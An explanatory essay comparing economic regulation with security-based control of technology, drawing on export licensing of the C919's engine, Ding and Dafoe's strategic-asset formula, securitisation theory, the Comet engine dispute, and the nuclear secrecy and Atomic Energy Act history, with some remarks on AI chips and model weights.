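# When Strategic Importance Turns Technology Regulation into a Security Matter: Nuclear Energy, Aviation, Export Controls and Advanced AI

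## What changes when a technology is regulated for security?

Governments regulate most technologies as products. They set crash standards for cars, stop telephone companies from dividing a market among themselves, and make drug makers show that a medicine works before it goes on sale. They add a second kind of rule for a smaller group of technologies because they have decided that these affect military power. They applied such rules to nuclear energy almost from the start, to parts of the aircraft, computer and satellite industries, and more recently to the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI).

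Economic regulation consists of public rules on prices, competition, consumer protection or product safety. Agencies normally make these rules in the open, and firms can challenge them in court. Product safety fits a little awkwardly under the word "economic", but agencies handle it in the same open way. Under security control, a government restricts a technology because of its effect on military power or national security. The executive branch usually decides, with limited disclosure and review.

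Chatterji and Murray (2025), in *How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation*, distinguish economic policy, which tries to raise living standards, from security policy, which puts people's physical safety first. The two aims can conflict, and Chatterji and Murray think scholars have barely begun to work out how to weigh them. Governments once sought sovereign control mainly over nuclear technology and a few specialties such as cryptography. Now, they argue, governments also want it over semiconductors, quantum computers, fusion and general AI.

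Political scientists use "securitisation" for the process through which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's theory of "strategic assets" is one attempt to identify which technologies warrant such attention.

### The basic vocabulary

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The American definition is slightly wider because *Part 730*, the introduction to the export rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adds uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military ones. The same rules cover some purely civilian goods, and some purely military ones that do not need the stricter controls the government places on arms.

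A licence is official permission to do a particular thing, such as selling a named machine to a named buyer. The government that grants it can attach conditions and can usually suspend it.

Export controls require government permission before certain things go abroad. They can also apply within the country. If an engineer in Ohio explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, American regulations treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export.

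Classification of information works differently. An official decides that disclosure would harm national security and marks the information secret, and from then on only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. That shuts out most of the government's own citizens. Export control leaves a technology in ordinary commercial hands at home and restricts where it goes next. (Confusingly, export lawyers also talk of "classifying" a product, by which they only mean finding its entry on the control list.)

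### One airliner under both systems

The C919 is a narrow-body passenger jet from COMAC, China's state-owned planemaker. Its LEAP-1C engine comes from CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France. Two separate groups of American officials have to approve the engine.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews designs for safety and approves them by issuing type certificates, under the procedure in eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. Any interested person may apply. The applicant submits the design, test reports and calculations, and allows the agency to carry out any inspections and tests it needs. If the design has a novel feature that the existing standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions intended to provide the same level of safety as those standards. If the product meets the standards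 and the FAA finds nothing unsafe in it, the applicant is "entitled" to the certificate. Officials have no general power to refuse one because they worry about what a future buyer will do with the product.

American and European regulators both certified the LEAP-1C engine on 21 December 2016, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM LEAP-1C Integrated Propulsion System Achieves Joint EASA / FAA Certification* (2016). But neither had approved the C919, the aircraft it powers, by August 2026, as Digital Journal reported in *China's C919 jet makes first international commercial flight* (2026).

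BIS is concerned with who might learn from the same engine. It worries most about the "hot section", the combustor and turbine, where parts must survive extreme heat. Know-how for building a better airliner engine can help a country build a better fighter engine. The United States once kept some of this technology on its munitions list, which covers military items, before moving it to the Commerce Department's dual-use list under "enhanced control". Under BIS's *Significant items*, a firm needs a licence to send commercial hot-section technology anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. There is no published standard an applicant can meet to get one, so officials decide case by case whether the export is consistent with national security and foreign policy. They consider the destination, the end user, the technology, the intended use and any assurances against diversion.

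In practice, BIS has often approved these licences. Its *Significant Items* (2007) recorded 153 approved licences for this category of engine technology in fiscal year 2006, worth $14.6 million, and no rejections of hot-section applications. BIS said the control was meant to monitor more closely where the technology went, a purpose it could serve even when licences were approved. The figures also leave out any firms that didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

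Safety certification and export control are connected at one point. A finished engine can move to a lighter export category once it has a civil certificate and powers a certified civil aircraft. In BIS's *Request for Advisory Opinion Regarding the note to ECCN 9A001.a* (2013), Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce, explained that such engines had by then "taken on the character of standard civil aircraft components". But he also reminded the company that it still needed a licence to send such engines to China for military use, whatever certificates they held.

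In late May 2025, the Commerce Department suspended some existing licences for sales to COMAC. Goytia (2025), in *US Halts Aviation Exports to China's COMAC, Impacting C919 Plans*, tied the suspension to a review of strategically sensitive exports to China, not to any fault in the engine. An industry source told The Air Current that the ban lasted roughly five weeks. GE confirmed on 7 July that deliveries to China had resumed (Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*). The engine had cleared its safety review more than eight years earlier, and its main customer lost and regained access to it without any change to the product.

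A passenger jet can raise military concerns because of the other work done by the companies involved in making it. In a March 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) raised this concern about SAM, a COMAC subsidiary and Safran's partner in one joint venture. SAM had helped make or repair more than 3,400 aircraft for the Chinese air force and navy.

### Six points of contrast

| | Economic regulation (the safety certificate) | Security control (the export licence) |
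|---|---|---|
| Aim | Protect passengers, consumers and fair competition | Limit what rivals gain in military power |
| Who decides | A specialist civil regulator | Executive departments, with defence officials consulted |
| Default | Most products are free to sell; where approval comes first, meeting the standard earns it | Most items are free to export; a controlled one needs a licence, which officials may refuse |
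| Published evidence | The standards and the reasons for them, though test data often stay confidential | The rules and some totals; rarely the individual decisions |
| Review | Agency appeals, then the courts | Mostly appeals inside the department |
| Nationality | A side issue | Often the main issue |

Safety law and export law both require official approval for some activities. People most often overstate the contrast between them when comparing what each allows by default. Under safety law, nobody may fly paying passengers in an uncertified airliner. Export law leaves most trade alone, and BIS notes that only a relatively small percentage of the exports under its rules need a licence application. The two systems differ in whether an applicant is entitled to approval. An applicant who meets the FAA's standards has a right to the certificate, whereas an exporter with a spotless record can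 still be refused a licence, or be granted one and lose it later.

The United States publishes little evidence about its export licensing decisions. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives totals, such as about 30,500 licence applications processed in calendar year 2025 at an average of 62 days each, but does not explain why a given sale was approved. Congress required more disclosure in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) describes a statute that makes the Commerce Department tell two congressional committees who applied, who would receive the goods, what they were worth and whether BIS approved the application. The law covers only recipients that are both in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and on one of two government watch lists. Some of the remaining secrecy is a choice, since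 the British government publishes its licensing decisions country by country in *Strategic export controls* (2026) and still runs a working control system.

The change that affects firms most is in how they can challenge decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people take agencies to court, but Congress exempted export control from those provisions. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under the older export law as "final and unreviewable". Congress kept the exemption, with two narrow exceptions, when it rewrote the law in 2018 (the text is on GovInfo). An exporter who is refused a license can appeal, but the appeal goes to the same department that refused it.

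Nationality matters a little in safety law. The FAA may certify a foreign-made product only if the United States has an agreement with the country concerned and that country's own regulator vouches for the design. Safety officials are judging whether the other regulator is competent, while export control officials are judging what the other state, or a person with its passport, might do with the knowledge. Of the 153 engine-technology licences in fiscal 2006, 46 were for foreign nationals inside the United States. Friendly relations with the United States also matter. In 2007 Canada was the only country exempt from the hot-section requirement, and Australia and the United Kingdom were exempted later.

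### What a control can fall on

The most obvious target of security regulation is a physical object. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip for AI work. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes American chip controls in general to the concern that advanced semiconductors could help China build military systems that run on AI.

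Export controls also apply to materials. China restricts exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries depend on, and these restrictions have caused delays for makers of heat-resistant coatings for jet engines.

Controls on knowledge are harder to picture and probably more intrusive. The hot-section rules cover drawings and explanations as well as parts. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels trace American attempts to control know-how back to the 1940s. They warn that such attempts threaten academic freedom and raise free-speech questions for researchers.

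Governments can also restrict trade with named firms. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that exporters may not supply with specified items without a licence, and it added 142 names in 2025. Governments can restrict people's work too, even when no product crosses a border. American rules bar "U.S. persons", wherever they live, from certain work connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons unless they have permission. The chip rules of October 2022 applied the same kind of restriction to Americans who support advanced Chinese chip factories.

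### Motives are harder to separate than procedures

Security controls on technology have not always served security alone. According to ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), the American export control system that developed after the Second World War was meant to ease domestic shortages, steer scarce goods to Europe under the Marshall Plan, and keep useful technology from the Eastern Bloc. The first two purposes were economic, and only the third concerned military rivalry.

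Historians disagree about when the balance shifted. In *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, Daniels and Krige treat the Export Control Act of 1949 as a product of the Cold War and date the turn towards "economic security" to the 1980s, when Japanese chipmakers threatened American ones. A reviewer in Phenomenal World objects that this is too tidy. In 1949 the Truman administration also wanted export controls to hold down inflation, and the dispute that nearly defeated the bill was about edible fats and oils. The reviewer has the stronger argument on this point, but it does not change what Congress and the executive did with the law once the Korean War began.

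Security and commercial motives are still mixed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China in trade negotiations*, a Reuters story of 1 October 2026, cites unnamed sources who said that the Commerce Department had slowed licences for aircraft parts bound for China and was limiting shipments to COMAC. They said the aim was to gain leverage in trade talks, at a time when Washington wanted better access to rare earths. If they are right, officials were using a security power to bargain over commerce. An official's stated motive is therefore a poor test of which regulatory system a technology is in. It is easier to check who decides, what they must disclose and who can overrule them.

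### The cases

The history that follows is mostly American. The United States has the fullest public record, with open hearings, court cases and declassified files, and its rules reach well beyond its borders. Lessons from it may travel badly to countries where courts and legislatures are weaker, or where the state owns the firms. The main dates are these:

- **1926:** Congress puts civil aircraft and pilots under federal safety rules.
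- **1946:** Congress makes nuclear energy a government monopoly.
- **1949:** Congress passes the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate controls on trade with communist countries.
- **1954:** Congress lets private firms own and run nuclear reactors under licence.
- **1970:** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect.
- **1994:** Governments disband CoCom; the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement takes its place.
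- **2018:** Congress puts dual-use export control on a new legal footing.
- **2022:** The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China.
- **2025:** The department issues a worldwide rule on AI exports in January and announces in May that it will not enforce it.
- **2026:** A June executive order calls for voluntary government access to leading AI models before release.

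Four questions connect these cases. When does a government move a technology from economic regulation to security control? How much safety does it gain from the move, and at what loss of openness? Can a later government reverse the move? And what do the answers imply for advanced AI, which had already begun to shift toward security control by late 2026?

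## What makes a technology strategic?

Officials attach the word "strategic" to a great many things, often when they want money or protection for them. Ding and Dafoe wrote *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) to pin the word down, so that people could argue about whether a technology deserves attention from the highest levels of government and at least mean the same thing. They multiply three factors:

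strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much the asset adds to military or economic strength. Electricity adds a great deal and garden furniture very little.

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone other than the person making it. A company that sells a precision machine abroad keeps the profit, but if the buyer uses it to make missiles, the seller's whole country faces the danger. Externalities can also be good. Some of the engineers a firm trains leave for competitors, which then benefit from the training, so firms tend to train too few. This factor is high when companies, or military organisations acting alone, would make decisions that are badly wrong for the nation.

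Nationalization here means the extent to which nations are rivals over those side effects, not the state taking over an industry. It is high when the benefits stay mostly in one country or come at another's expense, and low when they spread to everyone.

Multiplying the factors ranks technologies differently from adding them. Suppose someone rates each factor from 0 to 1 (these numbers are only for illustration). A technology rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 gets a strategic level of 0.036, while one rated 0.4 on every factor gets 0.064 and ranks higher. A simple average would put the first technology ahead, by 0.58 to 0.40. The factors are multiplied because any one of them, when close to zero, removes the case for state rivalry by itself. If there are no side effects, buyers and sellers can manage on their own, however important the good is. If the side effects reach every country equally, governments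 have more reason to cooperate than to compete.

Ding and Dafoe compare steel, aircraft engines and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that many countries are building together in France. Modern economies depend on steel, but many firms in many countries make it, so buyers can usually secure their supply without government help. ITER could bring large benefits that no company would pay for alone, but its members share the results. Aircraft engines rate highly on all three factors.

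Under this definition, an artillery shell can matter a great deal in war and still not be very strategic, because armies already have every reason to buy and guard shells.

### Cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways these side effects arise. One, the cumulative logic, applies where an early lead makes it easier to stay ahead. An established maker of aircraft engines has experience, customers and money for the next design, while a newcomer must spend heavily for years before its first sale. Private investors may decline to back a newcomer even when the country would gain from having such an industry.

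Under the infrastructure logic, a technology is strategic when it helps so many other activities that its maker can't charge for all the benefit. Railways raised the value of farms and factories along the line and also moved armies, but the railway companies collected only part of the benefit.

The dependency logic applies to goods that have few substitutes and whose supply a foreign power could cut off. Oil is the classic case. A refinery that buys the cheapest crude has little reason to protect the whole country against an embargo.

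A high strategic level gives the state a reason to act, but not necessarily to restrict the technology. Dependency calls for stockpiles or second suppliers, while the infrastructure logic mostly calls for spreading the technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, draws on other work by Ding to argue that wide adoption of a general-purpose technology adds more to national power in the long run than having the most advanced version. A government that believed this might fund the training of engineers before spending much on guarding secrets. Security control makes most sense where the main worry is what a rival would gain.

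### The Avon engine

In 1952 Britain put the world's first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, into service. A second version, with Rolls-Royce's Avon engine, was due in 1954. The Avon had an axial-flow design, in which air passes straight through the engine. Engel (2000) explains in *We are not concerned who the buyer is* that Soviet bombers lacked engines of this type and so could not hit targets in the continental United States. American diplomats spent nearly two years trying to stop Comet exports.

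In 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Nene and Derwent jet engines, and the British government agreed, partly because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. The foreign secretary warned that the Soviets might copy the engines in three to five years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Soviet technicians needed about 18 months, and their copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that American pilots later fought over Korea. By February 1949 the minister of supply was telling Parliament that Britain had no intention of selling the Soviet Union any type of jet engine (Hansard, 1949).

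The worry was that Soviet agents would get at the Comet's Avon engine through a careless foreign airline, since nobody proposed to sell Comets to the Soviet Union. The engine rates highly on all of Ding and Dafoe's factors. It affected bomber range, which mattered enormously. Rolls-Royce and the airlines would earn the money while Americans bore much of the risk, and any gain for Moscow was a loss for Washington. British officials tried to deal with the externality directly. No Comet could fly over communist territory, British technicians would do the scheduled maintenance for the first 18 months, and any spare engine in a foreign country would be kept in a building that the British owned and supervised. They also considered chaining the spares to the floor, with an embassy official holding the key, but decided that this was excessive. Washington still did not trust airlines with its security,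 but Churchill's cabinet refused to let it restrict the sales.

Both governments thought the industry was strategic, but they drew opposite conclusions. Duncan Sandys, the British supply minister, used the cumulative logic to argue for exports. He told Churchill that the industry was "of the utmost strategic and economic importance", meaning that Britain should sell Comets while it was ahead. The chief American negotiator admitted privately that American planemakers, which had not yet flown a jet airliner, were putting pressure on his side.

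Then Comets began to break up in the air, and Britain grounded them all in the spring of 1954. On May Day that year, Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with axial-flow engines that looked more powerful than the Avon. Axial-flow engines were as important as the Americans had feared, but Soviet designers had much less to learn from a stolen Avon than Washington had assumed. Scoring the Avon correctly in 1953 would have required intelligence about Soviet engine design that London and Washington evidently lacked.

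### Japan in the late 1980s

The American panic over Japanese technology is harder to judge. Ding and Dafoe use it to look for both false positives, which are assets people wrongly treated as strategic, and false negatives, which are strategic assets people overlooked.

Memory chips are a good test of what makes a technology strategic. Japanese firms took much of the world market from American firms during the 1980s. The US government responded with a trade agreement on semiconductors in 1986 and, from 1987, with public money for Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. It feared partly that American weapons and computers might come to rely on one foreign country for a basic component. But Japan was an ally, and South Korean firms broke its hold on the market in the 1990s, so in hindsight the alarm looks mistaken.

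However, the danger may have passed because the United States acted, and we can't know what would have happened without the trade agreement and Sematech. The most likely false negative is the spread of computers through ordinary American businesses, which drew less alarm than the contest over who made the chips but may have mattered more, if Ding is right about adoption.

### AI in 2020 and in 2026

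In 2020 Ding and Dafoe treated AI as a general-purpose technology, strategic under the infrastructure logic, and saw the chips it runs on as a likely source of dependency. Both judgements have held up well. Since October 2022, American controls have concentrated on chips and the equipment for making them. In *Digital oil*, whose title refers to the standard example of dependency, oil, Russell and McGravey (2025) call for a national blueprint to secure access to chips and influence the development of AI.

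People still disagree about which policy follows from the dependency logic. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then decided within months to let them resume, despite objections from national security experts described in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Supporters can argue that Chinese developers who build on American chips will keep needing them. Opponents can answer that China gets the computing power now and will replace the chips as soon as it can.

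The practice of scoring AI systems separately is more outdated. It made sense around 2020, when AI mostly meant systems built for one job, such as recognising faces or translating text. The writer Justin Sherman complained in 2019 that talk of an AI arms race lumped these systems together. Kot replies that this objection is weaker now that developers build general-purpose models and users adapt them to many tasks. The White House's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security concentrated on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A single set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can now be a strategic asset because whoever holds the weights can run a copy.

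The cumulative logic also looks stronger than it did in 2020, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. AI's importance was largely a forecast then, but it no longer is.

### Scoring four goods

The ratings below, which are not Ding and Dafoe's, are one plausible attempt to apply the formula to goods as they stood in 2026.

| | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
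|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | High | High | High | High |
| Passenger airliner | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Commodity memory chips | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Frontier model | High | High | Low to high | Low to high |

Uranium enrichment seems an easy case. It raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can keep enriching uranium to make material for a bomb. The seller earns only the price of the fuel, while the danger falls on the buyer's neighbours. Its rating for rivalry between states is still open to argument, because a new nuclear power alarms rival states alike, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

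The airliner's scores depend on whether one rates the finished aeroplane or the know-how behind it. A subpanel whose report the National Academies published identified the critical technology of commercial aircraft and engines as design, materials and manufacturing. The know-how behind the turbine, rated on its own, would probably score "high" three times.

Memory chips are in every computer, but several firms in more than one country make nearly interchangeable versions. If only one country made them, and that country were within reach of a hostile navy, the externality and nationalization ratings would both rise even though the chips had not changed.

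The frontier model has the widest range. While its developer keeps the weights secret, its home country has a lead that theft could end. If the developer releases it as an open-weight model, people in every country can download it. Nationalization then falls towards zero, and so does the strategic level. The model may be just as dangerous as before, but every country now faces that danger, and states have less to gain by competing over the model.

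The formula's ranking of goods also depends on which numbers stand for low, medium and high. If they are 1, 2 and 3, a good rated high, high and low scores 9, while one rated medium throughout scores 8. If they are 0, 0.5 and 1, the first good scores 0 and the second scores 0.125. The words don't determine which numbers to use, so the formula works better as a list of questions than as a calculation. Ding and Dafoe accept that nobody can fully test their claims.

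### Securitisation theory

In the theory of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, securitisation begins when a political leader or official presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. This is only an attempt at first, because an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", a line quoted in the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*. On this view, as E-IR's introductory article *Securitisation Theory* explains, security issues are not simply "out there".

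By 1949 British ministers had accepted that selling jet engines to Moscow was a security matter. In the Comet dispute of the early 1950s, American diplomats asked them to accept that selling airliners to friendly countries was one too, and they refused. Meanwhile the State Department was preparing Congress for another round of revelations about British sales. Congress was a more receptive audience than the ministers, although the engine was the same in both cases.

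It can be unclear which audience has to accept a security claim. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair got Parliament's agreement to invade Iraq without winning over the public. *'Securitization' revisited* finds the original tests of acceptance vague, and Stritzel (2007) makes a similar complaint about the theory more generally. One scholar has suggested treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted the claim. That is practical, but it becomes circular if acceptance is also supposed to explain the change. The audience is even harder to identify in export licensing, where it may be a few officials in a closed meeting. Later scholars have partly dealt with this by studying bureaucratic routines as well as speeches.

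The theory also leaves open whether the threat is real. Kot objects that accounts of this type describe how a policy aim comes to seem rational without taking a firm position on whether it is valid, which doesn't much help an official who has to choose. I think that is a fair criticism of the theory as advice, though giving advice was never its main purpose.

Its defenders can still warn that a government that labels a rival's civilian technology a threat may win support at home, but the rival may respond in kind and leave both less secure.

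### Evidence that would tell the theories apart

The two theories often answer different questions. Ding and Dafoe ask what governments should treat as strategic, while Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde explain how people come to treat something as a threat. Officials can persuade a government to control a technology that scores low on Ding and Dafoe's criteria without proving either theory wrong. The theories conflict only when both are used to predict what governments will do.

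One way to compare the two theories would be to ask engineers and economists to score the strategic importance of technologies as they stood in 1985, without telling them which ones governments later controlled. If the high-scoring technologies ended up under control regardless of who campaigned, that would favour the strategic-asset theory. If controls followed successful campaigns even for low-scoring technologies, that would favour securitisation. The experts would already know much of the history, so the experiment would work best on technologies that governments have not yet decided whether to control.

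Another way to tell security motives from commercial ones is to find a case where the facts changed but the politics did not. The May Day flypast of 1954 nearly provided one. Once Soviet bombers had comparable engines, American objections to the Comet should have faded if they came from fear of Soviet copying, and continued if they came from the planemakers' lobbying. But the Comets had already been grounded, so the two explanations could not be tested.

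The H20 is closer to the opposite case. The US government restricted the chip and then allowed its sale within the same year, a reversal that the chip's properties alone can't explain. Officials might have changed their minds about how much China depended on it, but only internal records could show whether they had new evidence about Chinese chipmaking or had found a use for the chip in trade talks.

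Kot's explanation draws on both theories. From the 1990s the United States generally approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would significantly help its military. As Chinese companies became more subordinate to the state, and civilian and military industry more entangled, American officials found it harder to tell these exports apart and moved towards restrictions on the whole country. On this account, whether a chip is a security matter can depend on which country is buying it. Kot studied only American policy towards China, and comparing it with policy towards other buyers of the same technology would test the explanation better.

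## How did nuclear energy become a government monopoly, and how did private firms get in?

Nuclear energy was a strategic industry from the start. Before 1939 uranium was a minor commodity. Potters and glassmakers used it as a colouring, and mining companies wanted the ore mostly for its radium. Physicists studied the atomic nucleus openly and often published within weeks. Between 1942 and 1945, the US Army built an industry to make a bomb. In 1946 Congress had to decide what to do with that industry, which the government already owned.

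### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Physicists tried to control nuclear knowledge before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled to England from Nazi persecution, began to wonder in 1933 how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus, which releases two more neutrons that strike other nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found such secrecy alien and suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

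Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard, by now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could test for these neutrons, saying only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

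Fermi and Szilard, at Columbia, had found the same thing. They sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, then talked Fermi into holding the papers back. At the end of the month their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

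Joliot refused in early April, which ended the scheme because it needed every capable laboratory to join. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought that a bomb, unlike nuclear power, was many years away. They wanted to publish first because that would help them raise money for power research. They also had the mistaken impression that an American group had already announced the same result. On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After it appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research.

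Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940, mostly by persuading people one at a time. He withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back another, which predicted that a reactor would make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. The most important secret may have been Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant carbon could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague made the same request and it stayed secret.

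German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published his figure, it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That assumes the Germans would have trusted it and had the money and factories to act on it, which is far from certain.

In April 1940 Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help restricting publication on fission, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June two physicists in California published work that was a step towards plutonium without realising its significance, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors proposing that his committee at the National Research Council screen papers on fission. Within weeks the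 committee controlled all American publication on the subject, though no official had ordered it to.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Katja Grace's verdict that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best, though he probably helped bring about the later censorship. The timing fits that verdict, since physicists accepted censorship while France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley admitted that he would have opposed Breit's plan six months earlier. Hatz also cites Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies undermined even the much stricter secrecy of the bomb project.

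### Soldiers or civilians?

The Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Engineer District. It built plants in Tennessee to enrich uranium and reactors in Washington State to make plutonium, and it hired companies such as DuPont to run them. The companies owned neither the plants nor the product. The debate after the war was therefore more about which part of the government should hold the monopoly than about private enterprise.

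In October 1945 President Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, told Congress that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Fermi, Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. Many scientists in the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected to its secrecy penalties and the chance that serving military officers would run the commission.

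The four main project sites agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, and in December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute that kept soldiers out of the commission. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and small military role, and according to the Nuclear Museum he persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board. The House wanted a military representative on the commission but backed down in negotiations with the Senate, as Time reported.

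The scientists got a civilian commission but lost most of the argument over secrecy to those who wanted tighter security. McMahon's bill had a section titled "Dissemination of Information", under which officials would release nuclear knowledge "with the utmost liberality". In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada with a source inside the atomic project. By the time Truman signed the Act on 1 August, Congress had replaced the section with one titled "Control of Information" (Wikipedia, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

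### What Congress did in 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made defence and security the "paramount objective", ahead of living standards and free competition. A new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Army's plants, materials, weapons and technical files. The president appointed its five civilian members with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job.

The armed forces kept a formal role in the atomic program under civilian control. A military officer had to head the AEC's division for military applications, and the president decided each year how much bomb material to make. The Military Liaison Committee had a right to information about anything it thought had a military use. If it disagreed with the AEC, the secretary of war or the navy could take the dispute to the president. The AEC at first had custody of the bombs, but The President and the Bomb's *US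 Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the military held nearly all of them from the Eisenhower administration onward.

Congress made all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country the AEC's property and compensated anyone who already had some. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough of these materials for a bomb in a reasonable time, although companies could run the plants under contract, as they had during the war. Private miners could still dig for uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or export more than trivial amounts of ore.

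Congress allowed the AEC to license private uses of atomic energy. It also included an economic regulation in this security law, telling the AEC to refuse or restrict licences that would encourage a monopoly. But the AEC first had to report to Congress on each kind of use and wait 90 days, and it could not license a commercial activity that produced fissionable material. Because a reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium makes plutonium, which is fissionable, as it runs, private companies could not in practice own power reactors.

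Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for making their material, and cancelled existing ones in return for compensation. An inventor who found a better way to enrich uranium could not patent it, but still had 60 days to report it to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) or describe it in a patent application. Inventors could still patent civilian nuclear technology, but if the AEC decided that others needed it, the owner had to let them use it for a reasonable royalty.

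The law also created an unusual category of information called Restricted Data. Congress defined it as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish. Restricted Data is secret from the start, without an official having to classify it as is normally required, so people later called it "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it.

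The AEC was nevertheless easier to challenge than export officials, because Congress made the AEC's decisions subject to court review from the start. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to this committee. Its members could therefore learn a great deal about the AEC's work, much of which other legislators and voters had to take on trust.

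Britain and Canada lost the access they had during the war. Congress prohibited exchanges with other nations on industrial uses until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The United States was then proposing international control through the Baruch Plan. The criminal penalties applied to disclosures that would help "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies. Most members of Congress did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the substantial rift that followed. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. In those years the ban arguably delayed Britain more than the Soviet Union, which had obtained design information from spies and tested a bomb in 1949.

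### How companies got in

Rivalry with the Soviet Union led Congress to open nuclear energy to private firms in 1954, much as it had led Congress to close the field in 1946. As Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of energy might drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". The hydrogen bomb also made leaders eager to show that atomic energy could do some good. Company spokesmen, meanwhile, told the Joint Committee that they could make no progress without access to the technical data.

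Nuclear technology was still as strategic, in Ding and Dafoe's sense, as it had been in 1946. But officials had come to think that sharing the knowledge would preserve the American lead in civilian reactors better than keeping it secret.

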